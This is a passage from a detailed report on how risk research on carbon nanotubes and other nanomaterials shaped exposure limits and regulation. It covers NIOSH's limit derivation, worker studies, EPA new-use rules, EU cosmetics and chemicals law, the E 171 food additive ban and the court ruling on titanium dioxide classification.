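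Ahmed and colleagues conclude from the two-year studies that thin, flexible nanotubes can also cause cancer in animals. This weakens the simple asbestos analogy, because tangled nanotubes had looked fairly harmless in the abdomen. In the lung, clumps of tangled nanotubes may themselves do the damage. In 2019, IARC's advisers gave multi-walled nanotubes high priority for re-evaluation, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, but the 2014 classification still stood in early 2025.

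### Why the early results were hard to use

A regulator needs to know how a given amount of a given material affects workers exposed to it. Many early studies did not adequately address the material, the amount or both.

Nanotubes vary in length, width, stiffness, surface chemistry and purity, and raw powder can contain up to 30% metal left over from manufacture. They also clump. NIOSH notes that large clumps tend to lodge where the airways meet the air sacs and cause granulomas, while well-dispersed nanotubes travel deeper and cause fibrosis. Two laboratories could therefore observe different diseases from the same powder if they prepared it differently.

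This may be why three groups got different results when they tested MWCNT-7 at overlapping doses in 2010. Kobayashi's group found only brief inflammation in rats, while Aiso's found lasting scarring. Porter's group found inflammation and scarring in mice, though at one of the higher doses the damage had gone after 56 days. Even when scientists measured their samples, the measurements were not always usable. One paper that Ahmed and colleagues reviewed gives a nanotube's diameter as 85 nanometres, plus or minus 1,600.

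Some cell-culture tests failed for another reason. A standard test of whether cells are alive uses a dye that living cells turn purple. In 2006 German researchers showed that nanotubes can bind to the purple product, which makes healthy cells look dead.

The doses caused the most argument. NIOSH's conversion factors give a rough human equivalent for Lam's lower dose, which was 0.1 milligrams in a mouse. A human's air sacs have about 1,850 times the surface area of a mouse's, so the equivalent dose is about 185 milligrams. A worker inhales about 9.6 cubic metres of air in a shift, and about 7.6% of such nanotubes settle in the air sacs. At 1 microgram per cubic metre, the limit NIOSH eventually recommended, the worker would take about 1,000 years to accumulate that dose. But in 2004 an employer might have treated nanotubes as graphite, for which the limit was 5,000 micrograms per cubic metre.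 At that concentration, the worker would accumulate the dose in about 50 shifts.

So critics were right that such doses were far from conditions in a well-run factory, but no nanotube rule barred an employer from allowing them. A fairer objection is that the mice received the dose all at once, which can overwhelm defences that would cope with a slow build-up. NIOSH had one way to check this, using rats that had inhaled the same commercial nanotube for either a single day or 13 weeks. Results from both groups fitted the same curve relating lung dose to scarring, which is reassuring but covers only one nanotube and one effect.

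The laboratory materials also differed from those in factories. Scientists often dispersed their samples carefully, whereas workers mostly encounter clumps, or dust from plastic that contains nanotubes. *Histopathology of the broad class of carbon nanotubes and nanofibers*, by Fraser, Hubbs and colleagues (2021), published eight years after the recommended limit, addressed this by exposing mice to the materials that American facilities made or used.

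### Better samples and better instruments

Routine work that risk programmes were well placed to fund solved some of these problems. In 2008 NIST began selling reference materials, which are samples with carefully measured properties that laboratories use to check their instruments. It started with gold nanoparticles and added single-walled nanotube soot in 2011. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, arranged for its members to test a shared set of nanomaterials. The US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences paid several laboratories to run the same tests on the same samples, and their results agreed better once they followed a common protocol.

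Such work made studies comparable, but it did not resolve the differences between mouse and human lungs or ensure that the samples, however well measured, were the right material to test.

Measuring nanotubes in workplace air was a separate problem, because ordinary dust sampling cannot distinguish them from other particles and a harmful amount might weigh almost nothing. NIOSH adapted Method 5040, which it had developed for diesel soot. A pump draws air through a filter, which a laboratory then heats to measure the elemental (uncombined) carbon on it. Outdoor air and clean parts of a factory usually contain less than 1 microgram of elemental carbon per cubic metre, so a higher reading near a nanotube process suggests a leak. If diesel exhaust or carbon black is nearby, someone has to examine a second sample under an electron microscope.

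In 2010 NIOSH estimated that the method could reliably measure concentrations down to 7 micrograms per cubic metre, a cautious figure that allowed for stray carbon on filters from different suppliers and batches. By 2013 its chemists had shown that the method could reach 1 microgram per cubic metre if they used blank filters from the same batch as a check. This requires running a pump at 4 litres a minute for eight hours, which draws in 1.92 cubic metres of air. At that concentration, the filter collects less than 2 micrograms of carbon.

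### How NIOSH derived the limit

NIOSH relied mainly on two studies in which rats inhaled multi-walled nanotubes for 13 weeks. The bulletin gives enough figures to follow one of them, by Lan Ma-Hock and colleagues at the chemical company BASF, from start to finish.

1. **Find the dose in the rats' lungs.** The rats breathed nanotubes for six hours a day, five days a week, at 100, 500 or 2,500 micrograms per cubic metre. The lung dose is the concentration multiplied by the hours of exposure, the volume of air breathed per hour and the fraction that settles in the air sacs. For the lowest concentration this gives 100 × 390 × 0.0126 × 0.072 ≈ 35 micrograms.

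2. **Find the benchmark dose.** This is the dose *d* at which the share of animals with an effect is 10 percentage points higher than among unexposed animals, or P(*d*) − P(0) = 0.10. The effect here was at least minimal inflammation with granulomas. A curve fitted to the results put the benchmark dose at 21 micrograms, with a lower confidence limit of 8.1.

3. **Convert it to a human dose.** NIOSH assumed that equal doses per unit of lung surface have equal effects. Human air sacs have a surface of about 102 square metres and a rat's about 0.4, so the human dose is 21 × 255 ≈ 5,400 micrograms.

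4. **Spread it over a working life.** A worker breathes 9.6 cubic metres of air a shift for 250 days a year over 45 years, or 11,250 shifts, and about 9.9% of these nanotubes settle in the air sacs. The concentration that would deliver the benchmark dose is therefore 5,400 ÷ (9.6 × 11,250 × 0.099) ≈ 0.5 micrograms per cubic metre.

This calculation assumes that the lungs never clear nanotubes. With normal clearance, the estimate rises to 2.7 micrograms per cubic metre. The other study, by Jürgen Pauluhn of Bayer, tested the company's Baytubes and gives 0.8 without clearance and 4.2 with it. So the best estimates of the concentration at which one worker in ten would develop an early effect ranged from about 0.5 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre.

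NIOSH did not consider a 10% risk acceptable. If risk falls in proportion to dose, the BASF study implies that a 1% risk would require a limit of about 0.05 micrograms. But employers could not reliably measure less than 1 microgram with the method, so NIOSH set the limit there. It acknowledged that some risk would remain and urged employers to keep exposure as far below the limit as they could.

| Effect after 45 years at 1 microgram per cubic metre | Best estimates of extra risk | Upper confidence limits |
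|---|---|---|
| At least minimal | 2.4% to 33% | 5.3% to 54% |
| At least slight or mild | 0.23% to 10% | 0.53% to 16% |

These percentages look more precise than they are. In the Bayer study, none of ten rats had thickened air-sac walls at 100 micrograms per cubic metre and nine of ten had them at 450, so the dose that would affect 10% of rats lies in a range that was not tested. The benchmark dose from the BASF study is below the lowest dose tested. Both calculations treat nanotubes as small spheres when estimating where they settle. Nobody knew whether such early changes would ever make a worker ill, and NIOSH accepted that the true risk of slight or mild effects could be zero.

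Other experts proposed different limits based on much the same evidence. The Belgian manufacturer Nanocyl divided the lowest harmful concentration in the BASF study by a safety factor of 40 to get 2.5 micrograms per cubic metre. Pauluhn took the harmless concentration from the Bayer study, 100 micrograms, and halved it to 50 to allow for differences between rats and people, without adding a safety factor. A group led by Karin Aschberger started from the same Bayer result and proposed 2. A Japanese government institute chose 30 based on four-week studies and planned to revisit the figure within 15 years. Proposals for the same product differed by as much as a factor of 25, but all were far below the limits for graphite and carbon black.

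The exposure limit drew on both public and industry research. NIOSH (2013) credited its own laboratory studies, observations in factories and published work by others. The two 13-week studies came from chemical companies, while publicly funded scientists supplied the risk calculation, the measurement method and most of the evidence on scarring. The measurement method had the clearest effect on the limit. In 2010 NIOSH had proposed 7 micrograms, although it already believed that workers could be at risk below that level. It lowered the limit to 1 microgram when its chemists could measure that amount.

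### Limits without legal force

NIOSH was the first federal agency to recommend exposure limits for nanotubes, as Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Recommends Lower REL for Carbon Nanomaterials* (2013) reported. It had already recommended a limit for nanoscale titanium dioxide, and it later recommended one for silver. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets binding limits, has not adopted any of the three.

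| Nanomaterial | Year | Recommended limit (micrograms per cubic metre) | What determined it | Binding OSHA limit (micrograms per cubic metre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide | 2011 | 300 | Lung tumours in rats, with a target of less than 1 extra cancer per 1,000 workers | 15,000, for titanium dioxide dust of any size |
| Carbon nanotubes and nanofibres | 2013 | 1 | The smallest amount the method could measure | None specific to them |
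| Silver | 2021 | 0.9 | Lung and liver effects in rats, with safety factors | 10, for silver of any size |

Titanium dioxide had the best evidence, because scientists had exposed rats to it for two years and could estimate the cancer risk directly. NIOSH set a limit of 2,400 micrograms for the coarser powder, eight times the nanoscale limit. The difference reflects the earlier finding that potency increases with surface area. For silver, the older limit was meant to prevent argyria, a permanent grey-blue discolouration of the skin. The new limit, about a tenth as high, is based on harm seen in rats that inhaled silver nanoparticles.

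OSHA did endorse the recommendations for nanotubes and titanium dioxide in a 2013 fact sheet. Its inspectors can also cite employers under the general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, though this is harder than citing a breach of a numerical limit. OSHA's inaction is weak evidence about the quality of the nanotube research, because the agency is slow to issue standards in general. OSHA adopted most of its limits in 1971, and in 1992 a federal court struck down its attempt to update hundreds of them at once. GAO found in 2012 that OSHA took more than seven years on average to develop a major standard. The EPA has used chemical law to impose workplace precautions on individual nanotube makers.

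### What companies said they did

Without a binding limit, the research could protect workers only if employers acted on it voluntarily. For a 2006 report, researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara surveyed 64 companies and laboratories on four continents about their precautions. Many had safety programmes specifically for nanomaterials and believed that the materials posed special risks. But the precautions they described, such as fume hoods, gloves and respirators, were much the same as those for any other chemical.

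Cassandra Engeman and colleagues at the same university surveyed 78 companies in 14 countries in 2009 and 2010. Managers reported being quite uncertain about the risks, but this did not make them consistently more careful or more favourable to regulation. Most said a lack of information was holding back their safety practices, yet the practices they described were at odds with freely available guidance. Engeman's group concluded that the guidance was not reaching industry. Few of the 45 American companies in the survey monitored their air for nanoparticles.

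That last result matters for the 2013 limit because employers who do not measure the air cannot know whether they comply. However, both surveys predate the limit and relied on what volunteers said about themselves. They show that several years of publicly funded toxicology and guidance had not yet produced widespread good practice, but they cannot show what happened afterwards.

### What workers breathed, and how they fared

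Air measurements are better evidence than questionnaires. Early measurements showed that exposure depended heavily on the task and the equipment. NIOSH describes a nanofibre facility where air samples contained 6 to 68 times as much elemental carbon as outdoor air, and samples from workers' breathing zones contained up to 170 times as much. In other factories, enclosures and local ventilation kept concentrations low, sometimes too low to detect. These controls were ordinary, since nanotube dust behaves much like other fine dust and industries such as drug manufacturing already knew how to contain powders.

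The most detailed American study is Schubauer-Berigan, Dahm and colleagues' *Association of pulmonary, cardiovascular, and hematologic metrics with carbon nanotube and nanofiber* (2018). Between December 2012 and September 2014, they visited 12 facilities and had 108 workers wear air samplers for at least two full shifts. The median concentration of breathable elemental carbon was 0.096 micrograms per cubic metre, about a tenth of NIOSH's limit. Only seven workers had exposures above the limit, but a few of these were high enough to raise the mean to 1.00.

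The limit may not explain these low readings, because the visits began before NIOSH published it and ended less than 18 months afterwards, and nobody had measured the same workers earlier. Employers may have been responding to the 2010 draft, following older dust-control habits or trying not to lose an expensive powder. The sample also probably makes the industry look better than it is, because companies volunteered and three of the 15 eligible ones refused. About 15% of the participants had never worked with nanotubes.

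Schubauer-Berigan and colleagues also found nanotubes or nanofibres in the sputum of 16 of the 90 workers who gave a sample, so some of the material was getting into airways despite the low concentrations. The true share could be higher because they examined less than 1% of each specimen. Exposure was not associated with lung function or chest symptoms, but it was associated with a faster resting heart rate and with respiratory allergies that began after workers started handling the materials. The researchers tested many combinations of exposures and outcomes, however, and warned that these links might not be causal. Participants had worked with the materials for only four years on average.

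Studies elsewhere have found more signs of inflammation. *Immunotoxicity of Carbon-Based Nanomaterials, Starring Phagocytes*, a 2022 review, describes two studies in which workers exposed to multi-walled nanotubes had raised levels of inflammatory proteins in their sputum. In one of the studies, workers also had raised levels of a protein associated with scarring. Another review, *Occupational Exposure to Carbon Nanotubes and Carbon Nanofibres*, describes changes in gene activity among workers who breathed an average of 2.8 micrograms per cubic metre, nearly three times NIOSH's limit.

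*Worse pulmonary function in association with cumulative exposure to nanomaterials* (Squillacioti, Charreau and colleagues, 2024) studied 136 workers in Italy, Spain and Switzerland. Those with higher estimated exposure over ten years were more likely to have poor results on two measures of airflow, after allowing for smoking. This is the most worrying human result so far, but it is hard to attribute to nanotubes because the instruments counted particles of any kind within a range of sizes. The researchers also estimated past exposure by assuming that earlier years were like the few days they measured.

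Toxicologists at NIOSH wrote in *Physicochemical characterization and genotoxicity of the broad class of carbon nanotubes* that the worker studies showed mostly mild effects with no consistent pattern, and that the workers had handled the materials for just under ten years on average. Mesothelioma from asbestos usually takes several decades to appear, so we can't yet conclude much about that risk from the absence of cases among nanotube workers.

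### The DuPont framework and the search for a changed product

In June 2007 the chemical company DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense published the Nano Risk Framework, a voluntary procedure meant to help companies use risk research in their decisions. A company describes a material and its intended use, follows it from manufacture to disposal, evaluates the risks at each stage, chooses precautions, records its decision and reviews it as evidence arrives. If data are missing, the company is supposed to assume the worst plausible case until it has tested the material.

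A coalition of trade unions and environmental groups rejected the draft procedure in April 2007, arguing that a voluntary scheme would delay regulation. DuPont made the procedure compulsory for its own nanomaterials. In 2011 the International Organization for Standardization published voluntary guidance that drew on the procedure, which brought it to a much wider audience. It is impossible to say how many other companies used the procedure, because none had to report doing so.

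The framework did lead to one decision against a material. DuPont had been considering cleaning up contaminated sites with nanoscale iron, which can break down pollutants in groundwater. After working through the procedure, it decided not to use the iron at its own sites until it knew more about what happened to the particles underground. The reason was missing evidence rather than a toxicologist's discovery of harm.

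A comparable decision about nanotubes is hard to find. Bayer stopped making Baytubes in 2013, and announced this about two weeks after NIOSH published its limit. The timing suggests the limit may have played a part, but Bayer said that potential uses were too scattered and too far from its main business, and nanotube sales across the industry had long fallen short of forecasts. Two of the companies that Schubauer-Berigan and colleagues considered for their study had also stopped working with nanotubes, but the paper does not say why.

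Redesigning nanotubes to be safer was at least technically possible. NIOSH cites evidence that chemical groups attached to a nanotube's surface may help the body break it down, and the injection studies suggested that manufacturers could avoid the worst hazard by making nanotubes short or tangled. But manufacturers choose length and surface chemistry mainly for strength, conductivity and ease of mixing, and no well-known commercial nanotube was designed in response to the toxicology. A company that had switched to thin, flexible nanotubes for safety might also have gained less protection than it expected, given the later evidence on them. Ventilation and enclosure would have protected its workers whichever kind of nanotube it used.

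## From risk findings to chemical, cosmetics and food law

NIOSH could only recommend limits. Binding rules on nanomaterials came from statutes on chemicals, cosmetics and food, which legislators had mostly written for other problems.

### How the EPA reviews a new nanomaterial

Under the main American chemical statute, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, the EPA reviews new chemicals before companies make them. In January 2008 the EPA decided that a nanoscale version of a chemical already on its list of substances in commerce is not new if it has the same molecular identity. Particle size is not part of that identity, so TSCA generally required no review of nanoscale silver or titanium dioxide, although federal agencies were paying toxicologists to study both. Later that year the EPA told manufacturers that carbon nanotubes might differ from graphite and other listed forms of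 carbon, and so might need a review. This distinction helps explain why so many American rules on nanomaterials concern nanotubes.

A review begins when a company files a premanufacture notice, at least 90 days before it starts production. The company must submit the test data it has, but TSCA does not require it to run any tests before filing. EPA scientists fill the gaps by comparing the substance with similar ones. If they conclude that the substance may present an unreasonable risk and that they lack the information to evaluate it properly, the agency negotiates a consent order with the company. The order allows production under conditions such as the use of respirators or a ban on releases to water.

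The EPA's *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances (23-3.5e)* explains that a consent order binds only the company that receives it, so the agency follows the order with a rule for everyone else. The rule treats any departure from the order's conditions as a "significant new use". Anyone planning such a use must notify the EPA at least 90 days beforehand and wait for its decision. Filing costs a large company about $45,000, including a $37,000 fee, and a small one about $14,500.

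Few companies file notices. By 2010 the EPA had issued over 1,000 such rules for chemicals of all kinds and was receiving about five notices a year. Most companies may have been keeping within the conditions, but some may have ignored them, and we can't tell which from the number of notices.

An order can also include an exposure limit. Under the usual arrangement, workers must wear respirators unless the measured concentration in the air is below a limit set for that chemical (EPA 2025). The EPA can thus impose a binding limit on one manufacturer, although OSHA has never adopted one for nanotubes in general.

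Congress strengthened these reviews in 2016. Until then, a company could start production if the review period ended without EPA action. Now it must wait until the agency has decided on the risk. This was a reform of chemical law as a whole, after decades of complaints about TSCA, so little of it can be credited to nanotechnology research.

The EPA reported its totals in the OECD's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026), a collection of updates from governments and other bodies. Since January 2005, the agency had received and reviewed almost 300 notices for nanoscale materials, including nanotubes, fullerenes and quantum dots (tiny semiconductor crystals). Six more notices were under review, four for multi-walled nanotubes and two for graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Outsiders cannot easily check what happened to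 all these materials, because when companies claim trade secrecy, the EPA may be unable to disclose that a rule concerns a nanomaterial.

### Two nanotubes, sixteen years apart

The EPA's *Proposed Significant New Use Rule for Multi-walled Carbon Nanotubes* (2010) used early toxicology to assess a nanotube that a company wanted to use in plastics and as a support for industrial catalysts. The EPA was concerned that the nanotube could affect the lungs and immune system and cause mutations, because of tests on other nanotubes and on similar dusts that dissolve poorly in the lung.

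The agency did not find that the company's plans might present an unreasonable risk, because the workers would wear protective equipment. It proposed a rule to stop others from using the nanotube without gloves, protective clothing and a full-face respirator, or for purposes the company had not planned. It also listed four tests that would help, including a 90-day inhalation study, but did not require them. The agency made the rule final in May 2011 (EPA 2011).

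The rule covered only that nanotube. When people asked whether such rules applied to all carbon nanotubes, the EPA answered that they did not. A manufacturer with a different nanotube had to go through its own review, so the agency could fit the conditions to the material but had to start again each time.

A more recent case is a multi-walled nanotube for batteries, known publicly only by its notice number, P-22-163. The number indicates that the company filed in fiscal 2022. The EPA published the final rule on July 24, 2026, and it took effect on September 22. Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *EPA Issues Final SNUR for Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes (P-22-163)*, describe its conditions:

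- **Use:** only as an additive in battery manufacture, and below a confidential concentration in the finished battery.
- **Equipment:** engineering controls that are at least 94% efficient overall during processing.
- **Respirators:** a protection factor of at least 1,000, or 50 at one confidential site and at sites that only recycle the batteries or certain other items. Once a company has measured exposure, the results determine which respirator it needs.
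- **Warnings:** possible eye irritation, genetic damage, cancer and harm to particular organs.
- **Water:** limits on releases during manufacture, processing and use.

A protection factor of 50 means the air inside the mask should contain no more than a fiftieth of the dust outside. A worker wearing that mask could therefore stay within NIOSH's recommended limit of 1 microgram per cubic metre when the air in the room contains up to 50 micrograms, or up to 1,000 with the stronger mask. This assumes that the mask fits and the worker keeps it on. The rule also requires employers to prevent exposure with enclosures, ventilation and work procedures where feasible.

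The 2026 conditions are more detailed than those proposed in 2010, and the warnings now include cancer. In the years between, Japanese researchers found tumours in rats that inhaled a multi-walled nanotube for two years. This change would be expected if the EPA had used the new evidence. But the 2010 and 2026 conditions covered different nanotubes with different uses, and the EPA had also gained stronger powers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the research.

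Much of this was routine. EPA's 2025 proposals also included a third substance, a metal oxide chloride for making electronic devices, which EPA did not identify as a nanomaterial.

| | Nanotube, 2010 proposal | Battery nanotube, 2026 rule | Metal oxide chloride, 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main health concerns | Lungs, immune system, mutations | Cancer, genetic damage, organ damage, eye irritation | Lung cancer, corrosion, organ damage, reproduction |
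| Respirator | Full-face, with a high-efficiency filter | Protection factor of 1,000, or 50 at some sites, until monitoring | Protection factor of 1,000 |
| Permitted use | Plastics and catalyst supports | Battery additive | One confidential use |
| Other controls | Gloves and protective clothing | Protective equipment and 94% efficient engineering controls | Protective equipment and a sealed box wherever feasible |

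The metal compound faced restrictions much like those on the battery nanotube. The EPA has a standard set of precautions for hazardous dusts and vapours. It would probably have applied some of them to nanotubes even without a nanotechnology programme, because older research on ultrafine particles and asbestos gave it grounds to do so.

### Missing data as a reason to restrict

In its 2026 update to the OECD, the EPA attributed these conditions, which limit exposure, releases and uses, to "limited data to assess nanomaterials". That explanation is unusual after two decades of research. The agency kept exposure low because it did not know the safe dose, rather than requiring companies to stay below an established one.

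This might seem to count against early risk research. If the missing data led to the restrictions, toxicologists may have contributed little, and better data might even have led the EPA to relax some conditions.

In the orders it describes, the EPA typically finds not only that it lacks enough information but also that the substance may present an unreasonable risk. The second finding requires some reason to suspect the substance, and for the 2010 nanotube, tests of other nanotubes helped provide one. A few animal studies can therefore justify restrictions long before anyone can calculate a safe dose, at the early stage when Collingridge thought a technology was easiest to control.

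The orders also give companies a reason to pay for better data. For several chemicals in its 2025 proposals, the EPA noted that the orders did not require the tests it considered useful, but that the restrictions would remain until it had relevant information and changed them. A company that finds the conditions costly can therefore pay for a study and ask the EPA to loosen them. But if the company can accept respirator requirements and a narrow list of uses, it has little reason to do so, and the data may remain missing for years.

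The TSCA record is good evidence that the EPA used nanotube toxicology, but weaker evidence that the toxicology changed the agency's decisions. Publicly funded research probably made the EPA's concerns more specific and its conditions somewhat stricter. It is less likely that the EPA would have left nanotubes unrestricted without that research.

### Asking companies what they made

New-chemical reviews give agencies no information about materials that are not subject to review. Regulators in Britain and the United States first tried to fill this gap by asking companies to report voluntarily.

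Britain's environment department opened a two-year voluntary reporting scheme for nanomaterials in September 2006 and received 13 submissions. The EPA opened its own in January 2008, after consulting the public and scientists on the design (*Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program*, 2008). Its "basic" programme invited companies to submit information they already had, and its "in-depth" programme asked them to develop new data. In its interim report of January 2009, the EPA counted 29 companies and associations that had reported on 123 materials, but only four companies had agreed to join the in-depth programme. The agency estimated that about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market had gone unreported, and concluded that most companies were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily.

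Companies had little to gain from voluntary reporting. It took staff time and might reveal commercial secrets or draw a regulator's attention to a product, while competitors that did not report faced no penalty. France later received far more reports by making them mandatory. From 2013 it required annual declarations from anyone who made, imported or distributed at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial, and it received more than 3,000 in the first year. The French count includes distributors, so it is not directly comparable with the British and American counts, but the gap is too large for distributors to be the main explanation.

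The EPA issued a compulsory rule eight years after its interim report. The rule required companies to report a nanomaterial's identity, production volume, manufacturing methods, likely exposure and known health effects (EPA, 2017). Each company had to report each form of a nanomaterial only once, and only what it knew or could reasonably find out. According to *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*, the EPA would use the answers to decide whether further action was needed.

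By May 2025 the EPA had received 90 reports, only one in the previous year. Most concerned metals or metal oxides, which new-chemical reviews tend to miss. The total is low partly because the EPA exempted materials that companies had already reported as new chemicals and those without unique or novel properties.

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), the campaign group that had worked with DuPont, criticised the exemptions when the rule came out. EDF (2017) wanted companies to report clumps of nanoparticles even if they were larger than 100 nanometres, because clumps can break up in use or in the environment. It also objected that the exemption for materials reviewed since 2005 would miss anything companies had learned about them after the review. But it welcomed the rule because the EPA could at last begin to collect basic information about risks.

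The voluntary schemes influenced policy mainly because their failure gave the EPA evidence that it would not get the information unless reporting was mandatory. Early risk research had helped officials decide what to ask, but they still needed the power to require answers.

### The cost of testing every nanomaterial

Choi, Ramachandran and Kandlikar (2009), in *The Impact of Toxicity Testing Costs on Nanomaterial Regulation*, estimated the cost of testing the nanomaterials already in use in the United States. The total would be about $249 million if most were safe and simple screening tests were enough for many of them, or about $1.18 billion if every material needed long-term animal tests.

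Choi and colleagues then estimated that companies would take 34 to 53 years to pay for thorough tests. They used a middle estimate of the industry's research spending and assumed that companies would devote a plausible share of it to safety. Spread over that time, the $1.18 billion cost comes to only about $22 million to $35 million a year, so the estimate reflects how much companies were likely to spend more than how fast laboratories could work. The time would fall as the industry grew or if governments helped to pay. It would rise if companies kept introducing new materials, which the estimate left out. Choi and colleagues recommended testing in stages, starting with cheap screens and reserving animal studies for the materials that looked most harmful.

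The upper estimate for thoroughly testing every nanomaterial on the market in 2009 is close to the $1.3 billion that American agencies reported spending on EHS research between 2005 and 2021. In principle, about that much money could have paid for the tests, yet in 2026 the EPA still described its data as limited. The agencies had mostly funded scientists' own investigations and better measurement methods rather than a standard set of results for each product, though some of that work had to be done before standard tests could be run.

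### European law on cosmetics and chemicals

European lawmakers tried to get those results by requiring companies to supply them, starting with cosmetics. The Cosmetics Regulation of 2009 was among the first laws anywhere with specific provisions for nanomaterials. From July 2013, companies had to mark nanomaterials in the ingredient list with "nano" in brackets, and notify the European Commission six months before selling most products that contained them. Colourants, preservatives and ultraviolet filters needed prior approval.

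Here too, lawmakers imposed a legal duty because the risks were uncertain, not because harm had been discovered. A scientific committee advising the Commission had reported in 2007 that it lacked the data to judge many nanomaterials in cosmetics, and lawmakers wrote in the regulation that information about the risks was inadequate.

The approval of nanoscale titanium dioxide in sunscreen drew on evidence from both industry and government. Manufacturers submitted the safety file, and NANODERM, a project funded by the European Union, had found that the particles stay in the outer layers of healthy skin. The European Commission's advisers accepted that the particles were unlikely to pass through the skin but remained concerned about the lungs. In 2016 the Commission allowed the material in sunscreens at concentrations of up to 25%, but not in sprays that people might inhale. Research on inhaled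 particles was the reason for the restriction on sprays, which was a small but real change to a product.

In 2024 the Commission banned a dozen other nanomaterials from cosmetics, including forms of copper, gold, platinum and silver. Its advisers had found reasons for concern, and companies had not supplied enough data to address them. TSCA might still have allowed a company in the same position to sell the material under restrictions.

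The European Union's general chemicals law, REACH, dates from 2006 and requires companies to register substances and provide safety data. The original text did not mention nanomaterials, so a company could register titanium dioxide once and say little about which sizes and shapes it sold. In 2018 the Commission added requirements for nanomaterials, which applied from January 2020. Companies must now describe each "nanoform" of a registered substance, meaning a version with a particular size, shape and surface treatment, and provide safety information for it or for a group of similar nanoforms.

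These changes rested more on technical work about how to identify and test nanomaterials than on particular findings of harm. The Commission had paid for much of that work through a series of expert projects beginning in 2009. Toxicologists contributed the general point that two forms of the same substance can have different effects. The new duties put that point into law and, at least in theory, made companies pay for the information.

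### Titanium dioxide in food

Titanium dioxide, known to food manufacturers as the additive E 171, also whitens sweets, sauces and chewing gum. Particles wider than 100 nanometres make up most of the powder's weight, but up to half of the particles by number may be narrower than that.

In 2017 a French team led by Sarah Bettini and Eric Houdeau published a study in which they gave rats E 171 in drinking water for 100 days. About four in ten developed small clusters of abnormal cells in the colon, which can be an early step towards cancer. France's food and workplace safety agency had helped pay for the study. In 2018 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the Commission, decided that this and other new studies did not yet justify changing its view that E 171 was safe, though it asked for more research. France suspended the additive's use in food from January 2020 anyway.

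By 2021 EFSA had much more evidence, including a large reproductive study in rats that industry had paid for after an earlier request from EFSA. That study found no harm even at high doses, but other experiments suggested that the particles could break DNA strands and damage chromosomes. EFSA's scientists could not rule out genetic damage, so they could not set a safe daily intake, and they concluded that E 171 was no longer safe as an additive. The European Union banned it in 2022.

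The withdrawal of E 171 is one of the clearest cases in which research on small particles led to a product's removal from use. Manufacturers had to replace the additive or accept duller colours. The case is also stronger evidence than most of the others that early risk research made a difference, because EFSA had reviewed E 171 in 2016 and found no reason to withdraw it. After that review, the body of studies on nanoparticles and the guidance for assessing them changed.

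Experts disagreed about whether the decision was right. British and Canadian government scientists reviewed much of the same evidence and found no adequate reason for a ban. In 2023 the international expert committee that advises the United Nations on additives reaffirmed that E 171 was safe at normal levels of use. They gave less weight than EFSA to experiments in which scientists had broken up the particles more thoroughly than food manufacturers do. EFSA replied in effect that it could not identify a size or dose below which the concern disappeared. Both sides accepted that the body absorbs very little of the material, but they differed on how to act when the remaining evidence is incomplete.

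Laboratories in Italy and Croatia told the OECD that they were developing ways to check whether food on the market complied with the ban.

### The cancer label that the courts removed

In a separate decision in 2020, the Commission classified certain titanium dioxide powders as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled, which would have required a warning on the label. France had proposed a stricter classification, but the risk assessment committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which runs REACH, recommended the milder one.

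The evidence linking titanium dioxide to lung tumours was older than any nanotechnology programme. In a two-year experiment published in 1985, DuPont scientists found lung tumours in rats exposed to the very high concentration of 250 milligrams per cubic metre. In 1995 a team led by Uwe Heinrich at a German research institute reported tumours at about 10 milligrams per cubic metre, using nanoscale particles. The team was studying diesel exhaust and had included titanium dioxide for comparison. NIOSH used both experiments to set the exposure limits it recommended in 2011.

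Manufacturers and users of titanium dioxide challenged the classification. Their main scientific objection concerned overload, which occurs when a rat's lungs contain so much dust that they can no longer clear it. Tumours that arise only because of overload may be poor evidence of risk to people at ordinary exposures. To judge whether the rats in Heinrich's experiment had been overloaded, ECHA's committee estimated how much space the dust took up in their lung cells, using the density of individual particles. But nanoscale particles clump together with gaps between them, so a given mass fills more space than that density implies. The committee may therefore have underestimated the overload.

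In November 2022 the European Union's General Court annulled the classification. It found that the committee had clearly erred in how it used Heinrich's study. It also held that the law allowed this label only for a substance with an intrinsic ability to cause cancer, whereas the danger here came from large amounts of fine dust in the lungs. On August 1, 2025, the Court of Justice dismissed appeals by France and the Commission, agreeing that the committee had not considered everything relevant to the overload calculation.

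The courts objected to how the committee had used a 25-year-old experiment to support a classification. They did not decide that titanium dioxide dust is safe. A new inhalation study with well-characterised particles at several lower doses might have withstood the challenge or shown that the label was unnecessary. Much of the money for nanotechnology safety had gone to titanium dioxide, yet the regulators still had to argue over how to interpret a comparison group from a study of diesel soot.

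The OECD reports that in October 2024 the European Union published a classification of some multi-walled carbon nanotubes as presumed human carcinogens, based on a German proposal. It covers tubes at least 30 nanometres wide and at least 5 micrometres long. Key evidence came from the two-year rat study of MWCNT-7 that Japan's labour ministry had funded. The study was a modern test of a measured material, and its results fit the older theory that long, rigid fibres are dangerous. The classification brings the tubes under strict European rules for workplace carcinogens, which require employers to look for a substitute before they rely on ventilation or masks. Unlike an American new-use rule, the classification applies to any product that fits the description.

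It leaves out thinner nanotubes, including the kinds that Nanocyl and Bayer made, although later animal studies suggest that some of these can cause cancer too. German authorities are now considering a proposal to restrict long-lasting carcinogenic fibres of any composition.

### Was the law too slow?

The European Environment Agency's 2013 volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a study of how governments had responded to hazards such as asbestos, included a chapter on nanotechnology. In it, Steffen Foss Hansen, Andrew Maynard and colleagues argued that governments had recognised the need to act early but had been slow to introduce protections. Regulators lacked much of the information they needed from research, and laws that set testing duties by tonnage could miss materials that companies made in small amounts.

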